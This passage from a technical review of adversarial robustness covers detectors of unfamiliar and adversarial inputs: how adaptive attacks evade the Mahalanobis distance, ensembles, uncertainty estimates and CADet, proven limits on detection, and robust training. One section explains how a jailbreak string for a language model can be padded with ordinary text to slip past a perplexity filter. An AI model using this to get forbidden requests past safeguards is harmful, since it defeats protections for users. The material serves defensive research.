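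They also measured how well low uncertainty identified correct predictions. For PostNet on CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 98.7% without an attack to 56.2% at an L2 distance of 0.2 and 7.8% at 0.5. Part of this fall occurs because the attack makes correct predictions rare, which lowers the area even for a random score. The failure to detect the attacks is better evidence against PostNet because it doesn't depend on how many predictions are correct.

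Kopetzki and colleagues then used gradients to attack the models' uncertainty estimates. These attacks made the models confident about unfamiliar inputs and uncertain about familiar ones. PostNet's flows did not prevent this, and its density estimates had already done poorly at detecting static attacks on images.

### The Mahalanobis distance under attack

The Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to a Gaussian density over a classifier's internal features. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested it on an attack that makes a large change to an image while keeping its label, rather than the usual small change that alters the label. The attack minimises the classifier's loss on the original label while keeping the altered image at least a chosen L2 distance from the original. The result can look like coloured noise to a person, while the classifier remains almost certain that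 it is, say, a truck.

In a pilot with five participants, people recognised 9% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by a distance of 12. A ResNet-18 classifier labelled all of them correctly with about 100% confidence. At a false alarm rate of 5%, MSP and energy detected none of these images, while the Mahalanobis distance detected all of them.

Borji then added the detector to the attacker's objective:

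minimise (loss on the original label) + λ × (Mahalanobis distance)

The table shows results at a distance of about 12. Borji fitted the second Mahalanobis detector on data that the attacker had not used.

| Weight λ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that kept their label | 100% | 100% | 99% | 77% | 16% | 11% |
| Caught by the attacked detector | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
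| Caught by the second detector | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Caught by MSP | 0% | 0% | 7% | 34% | 9% | 1% |

A penalty weight of 0.001 was enough to reduce detection from 100% to 0% without affecting the attack's success or the size of the change. As with TriScore, too large a weight ruins the attack. The second detector's failure shows that an attacker doesn't need the detector's fitted parameters, though this attacker did have the ResNet-18 whose features both detectors used.

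Changing the detector's design did not help. Borji tried using a separate covariance for each class and using an earlier layer, but an attack that targeted two layers together evaded every version. A detector based on similarity to the nearest training images flagged none of the altered images, even when the attack was not designed to evade it. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance caught only 43% to 50% of the images from the static attack, so the initial 100% detection rate depended partly on the network.

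Borji's attack has a minimum distance but no maximum, which gives it far more freedom than an attack that must hide the change. Fort defeated the Mahalanobis distance with changes too small to see. The weakness therefore appears with both very small and very large changes.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), another score computed from internal features, compares an input's distances to its nearest neighbours. Its designers argued that it was hard to evade because their own adaptive attack had failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that LID missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker targeted only the original classifier, with no knowledge of LID.

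### Perplexity filters for prompts

Density-based detectors of attacks on language models usually measure perplexity. An attacker may use an automatic search to find a string that makes the model comply when added to a forbidden request. The search chooses words and fragments for their effect on the model, so the string often looks like gibberish and has a high perplexity. A perplexity filter uses a language model to compute the prompt's perplexity and rejects any prompt above a threshold.

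The length of the surrounding text matters because perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token. Suppose a request of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) has an average loss of 3 nats per token, and an optimised string of 20 tokens has an average loss of 8. The request has a perplexity of about 20 and the string about 3,000. Together they have a perplexity of about 245, which a threshold of 100 would catch. If the attacker adds 200 tokens of ordinary text, the perplexity falls to about 30 and the prompt passes.

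A filter can avoid this dilution by checking short stretches of text separately, but more checks produce more false alarms. If each 20-token stretch has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an ordinary 240-token prompt has an 11% chance of rejection. Harmless prompts that contain code, strings of numbers or an unusual language are also likely to have high perplexity. Attacks that search for fluent text weaken these filters, because the attacker is then also optimizing for low perplexity.

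### Can one input fool every member of an ensemble?

The case for ensembles is that an attack on one network may not work on the others. Suppose an adversarial example made for one member of a five-network ensemble has a 30% chance of fooling each of the others. If these chances were independent, it would fool all five only 0.8% of the time, and the members would usually disagree about it.

This calculation applies only to an attacker who targets a single member. An attacker who knows about the ensemble can add up the classification terms of all M members,

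ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ_M(x′)

and search for an input that makes every term small. The members' mistakes then no longer occur independently, because the search looks specifically for mistakes that they share.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one. Two of their three combinations had components designed to work well together, and the third combined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker defeated every component and all three combinations with small changes to the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* cites this work for the observation that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest component.

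Defenders can reply that these combinations were too small. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes combining many weak defences, each of which is a classifier trained on images that have gone through a particular transformation. The system applies each transformation to a new image and combines the classifiers' answers, for example by majority vote. In its experiments, how well a transformation worked depended on the type of attack, and it was difficult to find a set of only two or three that worked against all of them. The results suggested that weak defences could complement one another in a larger, more varied set. However, these results cover a range of existing attacks and don't show what happens when an attacker optimises against the whole collection, which is the kind of attack that defeated He and colleagues' combinations.

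Ensemble members can also be trained to differ from one another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated thirteen published defences, including an ensemble trained this way, and got around all of them. The original evaluations had already tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have defeated every defence, and concluded that adaptive attacks always need to be carefully tuned to their target. A defence that survives a standard set of attacks may therefore still fail against one tuned to it.

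### Attacks on an ensemble's uncertainty

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to attack the uncertainty estimate. An attacker can lower it so that the system accepts an input that should have gone to a person for review, or raise it on ordinary inputs to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. In a hospital, for example, these false alarms might lead to unnecessary tests.

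They define an input's uncertainty span as the range of values that an attacker can reach within the perturbation budget. If U is the uncertainty and δ the change, the span runs from

the minimum of U(x + δ) to the maximum of U(x + δ)

over all changes within the budget. A threshold gives a dependable decision about an input only if it lies outside that input's span. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, an input whose uncertainty can range from 0.1 to 0.3 bits is always accepted, but for one that can range from 0.2 to 1.5 bits, the attacker decides. Ledda and colleagues argue that training against adversarial examples also narrows this span.

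Most of the earlier attacks that they review used the softmax outputs of a single network. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked a Bayesian neural network, whose prediction is the average over many sampled networks. The attacker chooses a target for the averaged prediction, such as equal probabilities for all classes, and minimises the squared distance to it:

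J(x′) = ‖q̄(x′) − target‖²

where q̄ is the averaged prediction. The gradient of J is a product of two averages over the sampled networks, one for the prediction and one for how it changes with the input. Arce and colleagues estimate the two from separate samples, because using the same samples for both would bias the result. The attacker only needs to be able to draw samples, so random predictions do not prevent the attack.

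Their test used a small network trained on MNIST digits, with notMNIST letters as the unfamiliar inputs. Without an attack, the entropy of the averaged prediction was low for digits and high for letters. Changes of at most 0.5 in L2 distance raised the entropy of digits so much that the network was almost useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but changes within the same limit nearly removed the difference in entropy between the two datasets. When Arce and colleagues kept only the predictions with the lowest entropy, as a system with a reject option would, accuracy was high before the attack and dropped sharply after it.

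A simpler experiment, using a two-dimensional regression model fitted to a small dataset, suggests why raising uncertainty is easier than lowering it. Most of the changes that raised uncertainty moved the input away from the training data, which an attacker can do in many directions. To make an unfamiliar input look certain, the attacker has to move it to a place where the model has learned to give a confident answer.

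These results concern total entropy, so they don't show how easily an attacker can control mutual information, which measures only disagreement. The network also had only two hidden layers of ten units. Kopetzki and colleagues provide some evidence from a larger task, CIFAR-10. They tested DDNet, a single network trained to reproduce an ensemble's predictions, and found that its uncertainty also failed to detect strong static attacks.

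### Altered copies and CADet

Self-supervised scores have a different advantage, because an attack meant to change a classifier's label is not designed to preserve a second network's performance on a task without labels. CADet uses a contrastive network to match altered copies of an image, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that adversarial changes interfere with this matching.

They tested it with three attacks on ImageNet photographs. The table gives AUROCs. The first two rows use no adversarial examples for training or tuning, and the last two do.

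| Method | Projected gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner attack | Single gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADet, contrastive network | 94.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| CADet's score, ordinary classifier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 83.5% |
| LID, ordinary classifier | 93.1% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| ODIN, ordinary classifier | 62.3% | 60.3% | 68.1% |

CADet's two components swapped the roles they had in detecting new classes. The similarity among copies of the same image, m_in, was about two standard deviations lower for images altered by projected gradient descent than for clean ones, while the similarity to other familiar images, m_out, differed by only about a third of a standard deviation. This supports the explanation that the attack disrupts the network's ability to match copies. It is also a reason to keep both components in a detector meant for both new classes and adversarial inputs.

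All three attacks targeted an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier and did not take the contrastive network or the CADet score into account. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew CADet was in use. LID had similar results in the same table, even though *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already described static attacks that LID could not detect, so static tests can establish little. The contrastive network's large advantage over the ordinary classifier may also arise partly because the attacks targeted a classifier of that kind.

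CADet's use of random copies might seem to make it hard to attack. But m_in and m_out are averages of cosine similarities, and both have gradients. An attacker can handle the random copies with a method called expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random transformations before each step:

gradient of the average ≈ average of the gradients

This method has defeated classifier defences that use similar randomness. One defence randomly resized each image and added a border of random width. Its designers called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, and the classifier kept an accuracy of 32.8% under their strongest attack. Averaging gradients over the random choices reduced the accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

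An attack on CADet would also have to fool both the classifier and the contrastive network. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on separate detector networks suggest that this is usually possible, but it might take a larger change to the input. Measuring how much larger would require attacking CADet itself.

### A detector-aware test of stability

A recent test of a related signal gives a rough idea of what might happen. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built a detector on CLIP, the image-text model. It compares an image with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers. Two of these measure stability by checking how much CLIP's response changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast:

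S(x) = average of cos(z(x), z(a(x))) over the small changes a

where z is CLIP's image vector. Like CADet's m_in, this score uses the similarity between versions of one image and needs no class labels. The full detector isn't purely self-supervised, because a small network learns to combine the 43 numbers from examples of clean and adversarial images.

Of the additions to the basic summary of similarities, the stability measures helped most against static attacks, raising the share detected on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 88.3% at a 5% false alarm rate. Vashagh and Razavi-Far then compared the full detector with four distance-based or density-based scores, using attacks adapted to each detector. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three attacks, one of which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours.

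| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.3% | 73.2% |
| Kernel density | 68.9% | 75.2% |
| LID | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Full detector with stability measures | 79.3% | 83.8% |

The full detector did best, but its average AUROC against static versions of the same three attacks was above 98% on both datasets with the same type of CLIP model. The paper tests the separate contribution of the stability measures only against static attacks, so they may not be the source of the full detector's advantage here.

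The density and distance scores also did much better here than the Mahalanobis distance did in Borji's test, possibly because these attacks were weaker. The paper says little about how the attacks balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector, and both Borji's and TriScore's results depended heavily on that balance. So the figures are best read as upper limits on performance against a well-tuned attacker.

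### What evasion cost the attacker

The most useful measure of how much a defence hinders an attacker is how much larger it forces the attacker's changes to the input to be, because a large enough increase would make the attack visible. By that measure, the best recorded result comes from dropout, which averages over many networks. It forced Carlini and Wagner to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, a bigger increase than kernel density caused on either dataset. PixelDefend raised accuracy from about zero to only 9% when the limit on the size of the changes stayed the same. In Borji's test, evading the Mahalanobis distance required no measurable increase.

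It is not known how much an attacker must change an input to evade CADet. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's AUROCs suggest that measuring stability may make evasion harder, but they don't measure the size of the change the attacker needed.

An attack on an ensemble of ten networks also takes roughly ten times as much computation per step as an attack on one network, but the defender must run all ten on every input, including the harmless ones. If an attacker ran 40 steps against CADet and averaged over 50 copies at each step, one image would take 2,000 forward and backward passes through the contrastive network. That is a lot of computation for someone who wants to alter millions of images, but manageable for someone who needs only one to get through.

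## Which limits on detection have been proved?

If its assumptions hold, a proof can show that every possible detector would fail, while experiments can only show that particular detectors do. The theorem about confidence in ReLU networks covers only one kind of network, but the results below apply to detectors of any design.

### No score beats chance on every unfamiliar distribution

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider a detector that has access to the exact familiar distribution P and gives each input a single score. They prove that for any such score there is another distribution Q on which the detector does no better than chance. The proof assumes only that different familiar inputs sometimes share a score, which is hard to avoid when a detector reduces an image's 3,072 pixel values to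 one number.

Four possible images are enough to show the idea. Suppose the score is an image's probability under P.

| Image | Probability under P | Score | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.3 | 60% |
| B | 30% | 0.3 | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0.2 | 40% |
| D | 20% | 0.2 | 0% |

Under both distributions, 60% of inputs score 0.3 and 40% score 0.2. A threshold between those scores rejects 40% of inputs from either source, and the AUROC is 50%, even though Q never produces B or D. The general proof likewise groups inputs by score, keeps each group's total probability fixed, and moves probability between inputs within each group.

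A different score can detect Q. Rejecting A and C catches every input from Q, with a false alarm rate of 50% and an AUROC of 75%. No detector can do better, because A and C can come from either distribution. But the same score has an AUROC of only 25% on a distribution that produces only B and D.

Zhang and colleagues also give a continuous example. If P is a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the origin, with equal variance in every direction, the density of a point depends only on its distance from the origin. Moving every sample onto a diagonal line without changing that distance produces a very different distribution whose samples have the same densities under P. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell the two distributions apart, because both use only the density.

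A detector could still work on new classes without contradicting the theorem. The Q in the proof depends on the score, and it produces only inputs that P can also produce, in different proportions. Few operators would want to reject such inputs. The theorem also applies only to single inputs. Ten images from Q would look suspicious together, since P has only a 0.1% chance of producing ten images without a B or a D.

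If P and Q don't overlap, a perfect density model detects every input from Q, because P gives those inputs zero density. A change of coordinates can reorder positive densities but can't make a zero density positive. Like Kamkari and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues think that CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap and that small errors in the learned density cause the high likelihoods of the house-number images in SVHN, though they admit that nobody can test for overlap.

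Specifying the unfamiliar distribution in advance removes the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to give clothing images high likelihoods and MNIST digits low ones. Its AUROC for detecting digits was 100%, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training, and its average log-likelihood for clothing was only slightly lower. This result does not show how well the model would detect other kinds of unfamiliar images.

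### What makes detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask what a developer has to assume in order to learn a detector from familiar examples alone. An algorithm receives n labelled familiar examples and chooses a classifier with a reject option from a set H, such as all networks of a certain size. If a share α of future inputs is unfamiliar, the classifier's risk is

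R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in and R_out are its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Each possible situation is a pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar distribution. Detection is learnable for a collection of pairs if the algorithm's average risk approaches the lowest risk in H as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection. This is a demanding standard, and a detector that doesn't meet it may still do much better than chance.

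Overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can make learning to detect unfamiliar inputs impossible. In the four-image example, if α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar, accepting everything has a risk of α, while rejecting A and C has a risk of (1 − α)/2. Accepting everything is better if 10% of inputs are unfamiliar (a risk of 10% versus 45%), but worse if 90% are (90% versus 5%). Familiar examples contain no information about α, so no algorithm can reliably use them to make the right choice.

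In the proof, what the algorithm learns doesn't depend on α, so a graph of its average risk against α is a straight line. The lowest possible risk in the example rises from 0 to 1/3 and then falls back to 0, which no straight line can match. Fang and colleagues show that the same problem arises for any overlapping pair if some classifiers in H make no errors on familiar inputs and others make none on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that rejects everything meets the second requirement.

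Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable for the collection of all non-overlapping pairs if H has these properties:

- for every input, at least one classifier in H rejects it;
- there is no limit to how many different inputs a classifier in H can accept;
- H has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

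Networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary classification this normally guarantees that learning is possible, but here it means that H isn't flexible enough to handle every arrangement of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the paper, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so using a measure that doesn't depend on α doesn't solve the problem.

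Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable:

- The distributions don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough.
- Only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, and inputs are bounded. For each familiar distribution, one classifier must be close to the best both on that distribution and on every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany it.
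- The average of the familiar and unfamiliar densities stays between fixed positive limits on a region of finite size, H is not too complex, and for every pair H contains a classifier that makes no errors.
- Every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one, and all inputs lie in a closed, bounded region. A nearest-neighbour detector then works, given enough data and a learnable classification task.

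Digital images technically meet the requirement of finitely many inputs, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32 × 32 colour images. A guarantee that holds as the data grow without limit therefore has little bearing on a training set of 50,000 photographs.

Fang and colleagues present their results as theoretical support for softmax and energy scores. The theorems show that, under the stated conditions, some algorithm can find a network whose softmax or energy scores separate the two kinds of input, but not that ordinary classification training finds such a network. Li and colleagues attribute the failures of such detectors to that training, not to any fundamental difficulty of detection.

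### Later corrections to the learnability results

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the standard. An algorithm must still be able to reach any desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the familiar distribution. In the table, "bounded" means that the region of familiar inputs has a known maximum width.

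| Assumption about the two distributions | Learnable if the number of examples may vary | Learnable with one number for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known τ | Yes | Only guaranteed if bounded |
| No overlap, and one of the densities is smooth | Yes | Only guaranteed if bounded |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
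| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The first row strengthens the earlier impossibility result because it holds even if the algorithm can choose any detector. Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever H has a finite VC dimension and contains an error-free classifier for every pair. Their counterexample is a set of classifiers, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. This set has a VC dimension of 1. If the excluded number is the only unfamiliar input, an algorithm cannot identify it from any finite set of familiar numbers. If the algorithm accepts numbers it has not seen, it may accept the unfamiliar one, and if it rejects them all, it will reject almost every familiar input.

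They also prove that, for any learning rule, some non-overlapping pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions gives an expected error of at least about α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

The algorithm for distributions with a gap accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because the gap is wider than τ, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. But it can need an enormous number of examples. Covering a ball-shaped region with balls a tenth as wide takes at least 10^d of them in d dimensions, or 10²⁰ if d is 20.

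The results for smooth densities partly answer Fang and colleagues' open question of when near detection is possible. If the density of familiar inputs is smooth, it can't drop suddenly to zero at the edge of the unfamiliar region, so few familiar inputs lie close to that edge. A detector can then estimate the density and reject inputs where it is low, with few false alarms, but the developer needs to know in advance how smooth the density is. Garov and Chaudhuri also note that when α is known, detection is sometimes learnable even if the distributions overlap.

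### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

Adversarial inputs differ from unfamiliar ones in that the attacker starts from a familiar input and may change it only slightly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, a defence that may reject such inputs can withstand changes at most twice as large as one that must label them correctly.

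A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each input within ε of x. A classifier without a reject option is robust only if it labels all of those inputs correctly.

Tramèr turns a detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. Given an input x̂ that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2, the classifier does the following:

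1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.

The search always has something to find, because the original image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and a robust detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input x′ instead, but

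D(x, x′) ≤ D(x, x̂) + D(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector's robustness covers every input within ε of x. Since the detector accepts x′, it must give x′ the right label. The new classifier can therefore fail only on images where the detector was not robust, so its robust accuracy is at least as high as the detector's.

Error-correcting codes follow the same principle. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in the three copies but can correct only one.

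The converse of the theorem also holds, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. It may reject more clean images, so its ordinary accuracy can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors at twice the distance. If no classifier can exceed a certain robust accuracy at ε without giving up ordinary accuracy, no detector can do so at 2ε. (The paper writes ε/2 here, but its theorem gives 2ε.)

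### Why an impractical search is still a useful check

The search in the second step is far too slow to complete. If each value in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to four brightness levels in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, inputs to check. Gradient methods might find an accepted input, but a neural network's outputs are too irregular to guarantee that they will.

Even so, the reduction can show that a detection claim is implausible. The new classifier uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no more training data. Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computation. For instance, training on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new images. A slow classifier that was far more robust than any existing one would therefore be a major breakthrough.

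If a paper claims 90% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255, then a classifier must exist with 90% robust accuracy when the limit is 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that lower limit, so either the claim is wrong or the detector implies a breakthrough in robust classification.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting the false alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate from 100%. This may underestimate robust accuracy, because the same image can count towards more than one of these rates. The 14 include the Mahalanobis detector of Lee et al. (2018) and detectors by Raghuram et al. (2021), Miller et al. (2019), Yu et al. (2019) and Roth et al. (2019).

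| Detector | Images | Budget claimed | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Yu | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | At least 7% | 5% |
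| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than the best known one. The exceptions were the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues (2019). The evidence is weaker for Yu and colleagues' detector, where the difference is only two points. The MNIST claim in the first row is the least believable, because a distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one real digit with another.

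Most of these papers tested only static attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. The check is therefore unfair to designers who claimed only that their detector catches certain attacks. Passing is also weak evidence of robustness, because a false claim can be modest enough to look plausible.

Claims with a mathematical guarantee closely match the factor of two. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% for perturbations of up to 8/255.

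### Attacks outside the reduction

The reduction doesn't cover unfamiliar images that an attacker has altered to look familiar, because the proof starts from an image with a correct label. The proof also needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts neighbouring changed pixels, doesn't satisfy it.

Tramèr's proof also doesn't apply to detectors that are robust only against attackers who lack a secret. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports detection rates of 84% to 90% against attackers who know the detector's design but not a secret string of bits. The proof requires a detector that is robust on every input within the budget, including inputs that only someone with the secret could find. The search in Tramèr's construction would use the secret, so it might return a wrongly labelled input that no outside attacker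 could have found. The reported rates therefore don't imply an equally robust classifier, and they depend on the string staying secret.

Other results concern what is possible with limited computation. Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that every classification task allows at least one of an attack that transfers between models, a defence that detects attacks, or a watermark. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) builds on this proof and constructs a task with a transferable attack, assuming that secure public-key encryption exists. Such constructions show that cryptography can produce tasks that favour the attacker, but they do not show that classifying photographs is one of those tasks.

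### Why benchmark scores can still be high

None of these theorems rules out an AUROC of 99% on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues prove that every score fails on some distribution, but a benchmark tests only a few, and its designers didn't choose them to defeat that score. Fang and colleagues prove that no single algorithm can succeed on every pair of distributions in some large collections. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are only one pair, and a developer who has seen results on that pair can choose a score that suits it.

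Benchmarks may also meet the conditions under which detection is learnable. House numbers and photographs of animals differ in content and style, so a gap between them is plausible, at least in a suitable feature space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data have such helpful properties and because tests use average rather than worst cases. Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure gaps or smoothness in any benchmark.

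Tramèr's theorem on adversarial inputs concerns the worst input within the perturbation budget around each image, whereas a benchmark of static attacks includes only a few of the inputs within that budget.

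## Can a detector be made robust by training or certification?

The proofs do not rule out a detector that withstands attacks within a limited budget. The most direct way to build one is to attack the network during training and correct its answers. Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks make overconfident predictions far from their training data, also tested two ways of training a network to have low confidence on noise.

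Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises high confidence on them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) first searches near each noise image z for the image on which the network is most confident, and penalises that one instead:

CEDA penalty: average of log MSP(z)
ACET penalty: average of the largest log MSP(u) over all u with ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ 0.3

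The search takes 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 networks with maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. For "altered noise", an attacker used 200 steps to change noise images so that the confidence rose. The detector should also reject the adversarial examples, which were made from familiar test images.

| Inputs to reject | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
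|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered noise | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN house numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 3.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |

CEDA detected random noise perfectly but almost never detected altered noise. Results were similar on the other training sets except MNIST, where training on random noise was enough.

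| Training data | Altered noise, ordinary | Altered noise, CEDA | Altered noise, ACET | Adversarial examples, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.1% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 69.2% |
| SVHN | 0.4% | 6.2% | 100% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 99.8% | 26.7% |

ACET withstood attacks that started from noise, the kind of input it had trained on, but on CIFAR-100 photographs it was no better than ordinary training even without an attack. It did no better than chance on adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 images, though that test was severe because each pixel value could change by 0.1, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255.

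### Training on altered photographs

Two later methods, ATOM and ALOE, replace the noise with natural outliers, the photographs of other things that outlier exposure uses. ATOM trains an extra "none of these" class on outliers, some of which it first alters to look familiar. ALOE uses the outlier exposure loss, but replaces each image, whether familiar or an outlier, with the altered version within the budget that makes the loss largest.

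*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) shows why it matters to alter both familiar and unfamiliar inputs during training. In a two-dimensional example, small networks trained against attacks on only one kind of input withstood only attacks on that kind. A network trained against attacks on both kinds withstood both.

Their own method, HALO, separates correct answers from stable ones. If δ is a change within the budget, its loss for a familiar image x with label y is

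−log p_y(x) + β × largest KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) + γ × helper term

and its loss for an outlier x′ is

KL(p(x′) ‖ equal probabilities) + β × largest KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x′ + δ))

The KL terms with δ penalise any change an attacker could cause in the outputs. The helper term uses an image twice as far from the original, x + 2δ, and trains the network to give it the label that an ordinary network gives to x + δ. This discourages the network from keeping its output unchanged well beyond the perturbation budget, which would lower accuracy on ordinary images.

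Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained all the methods below on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. The AUROCs are averages over six unfamiliar datasets. TRADES is adversarial training for classification only, without outliers, and ATD trains a separate discriminator on the features of a robust classifier.

| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
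|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

ATOM had the best AUROC without an attack. It was somewhat robust to attacks on the side (familiar or unfamiliar images) it had trained on, but had almost no robustness to attacks on the other. Training with outliers helped ALOE on unaltered images, but under attack it did worse than TRADES, which was trained without them. HALO had the best average in every column with an attack, but when CIFAR-100 was the unfamiliar data and both sides were attacked, its AUROC was 48.9%, slightly worse than chance.

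These attacks were detector-aware, but those on HALO and ALOE raised or lowered the entropy of the softmax outputs, while the detector used GEN, a generalised form of entropy. Attacking GEN directly might work slightly better.

### A flatter loss and a weaker test

Adversarial training can make the loss change sharply with small changes in the network's weights, so that training settles on poor weights. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) addresses this with a method called SaGD. Before each update, SaGD moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most and uses the gradient from there for the update. This favours weights for which the loss stays low when they change slightly. The detector then measures how far an image's features lie from those of nearby training images, and it needs no outliers.

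The table gives FPR95 averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 23.6% | 66.1% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| ATD | 27.5% | 57.0% | 63.0% | 73.8% |
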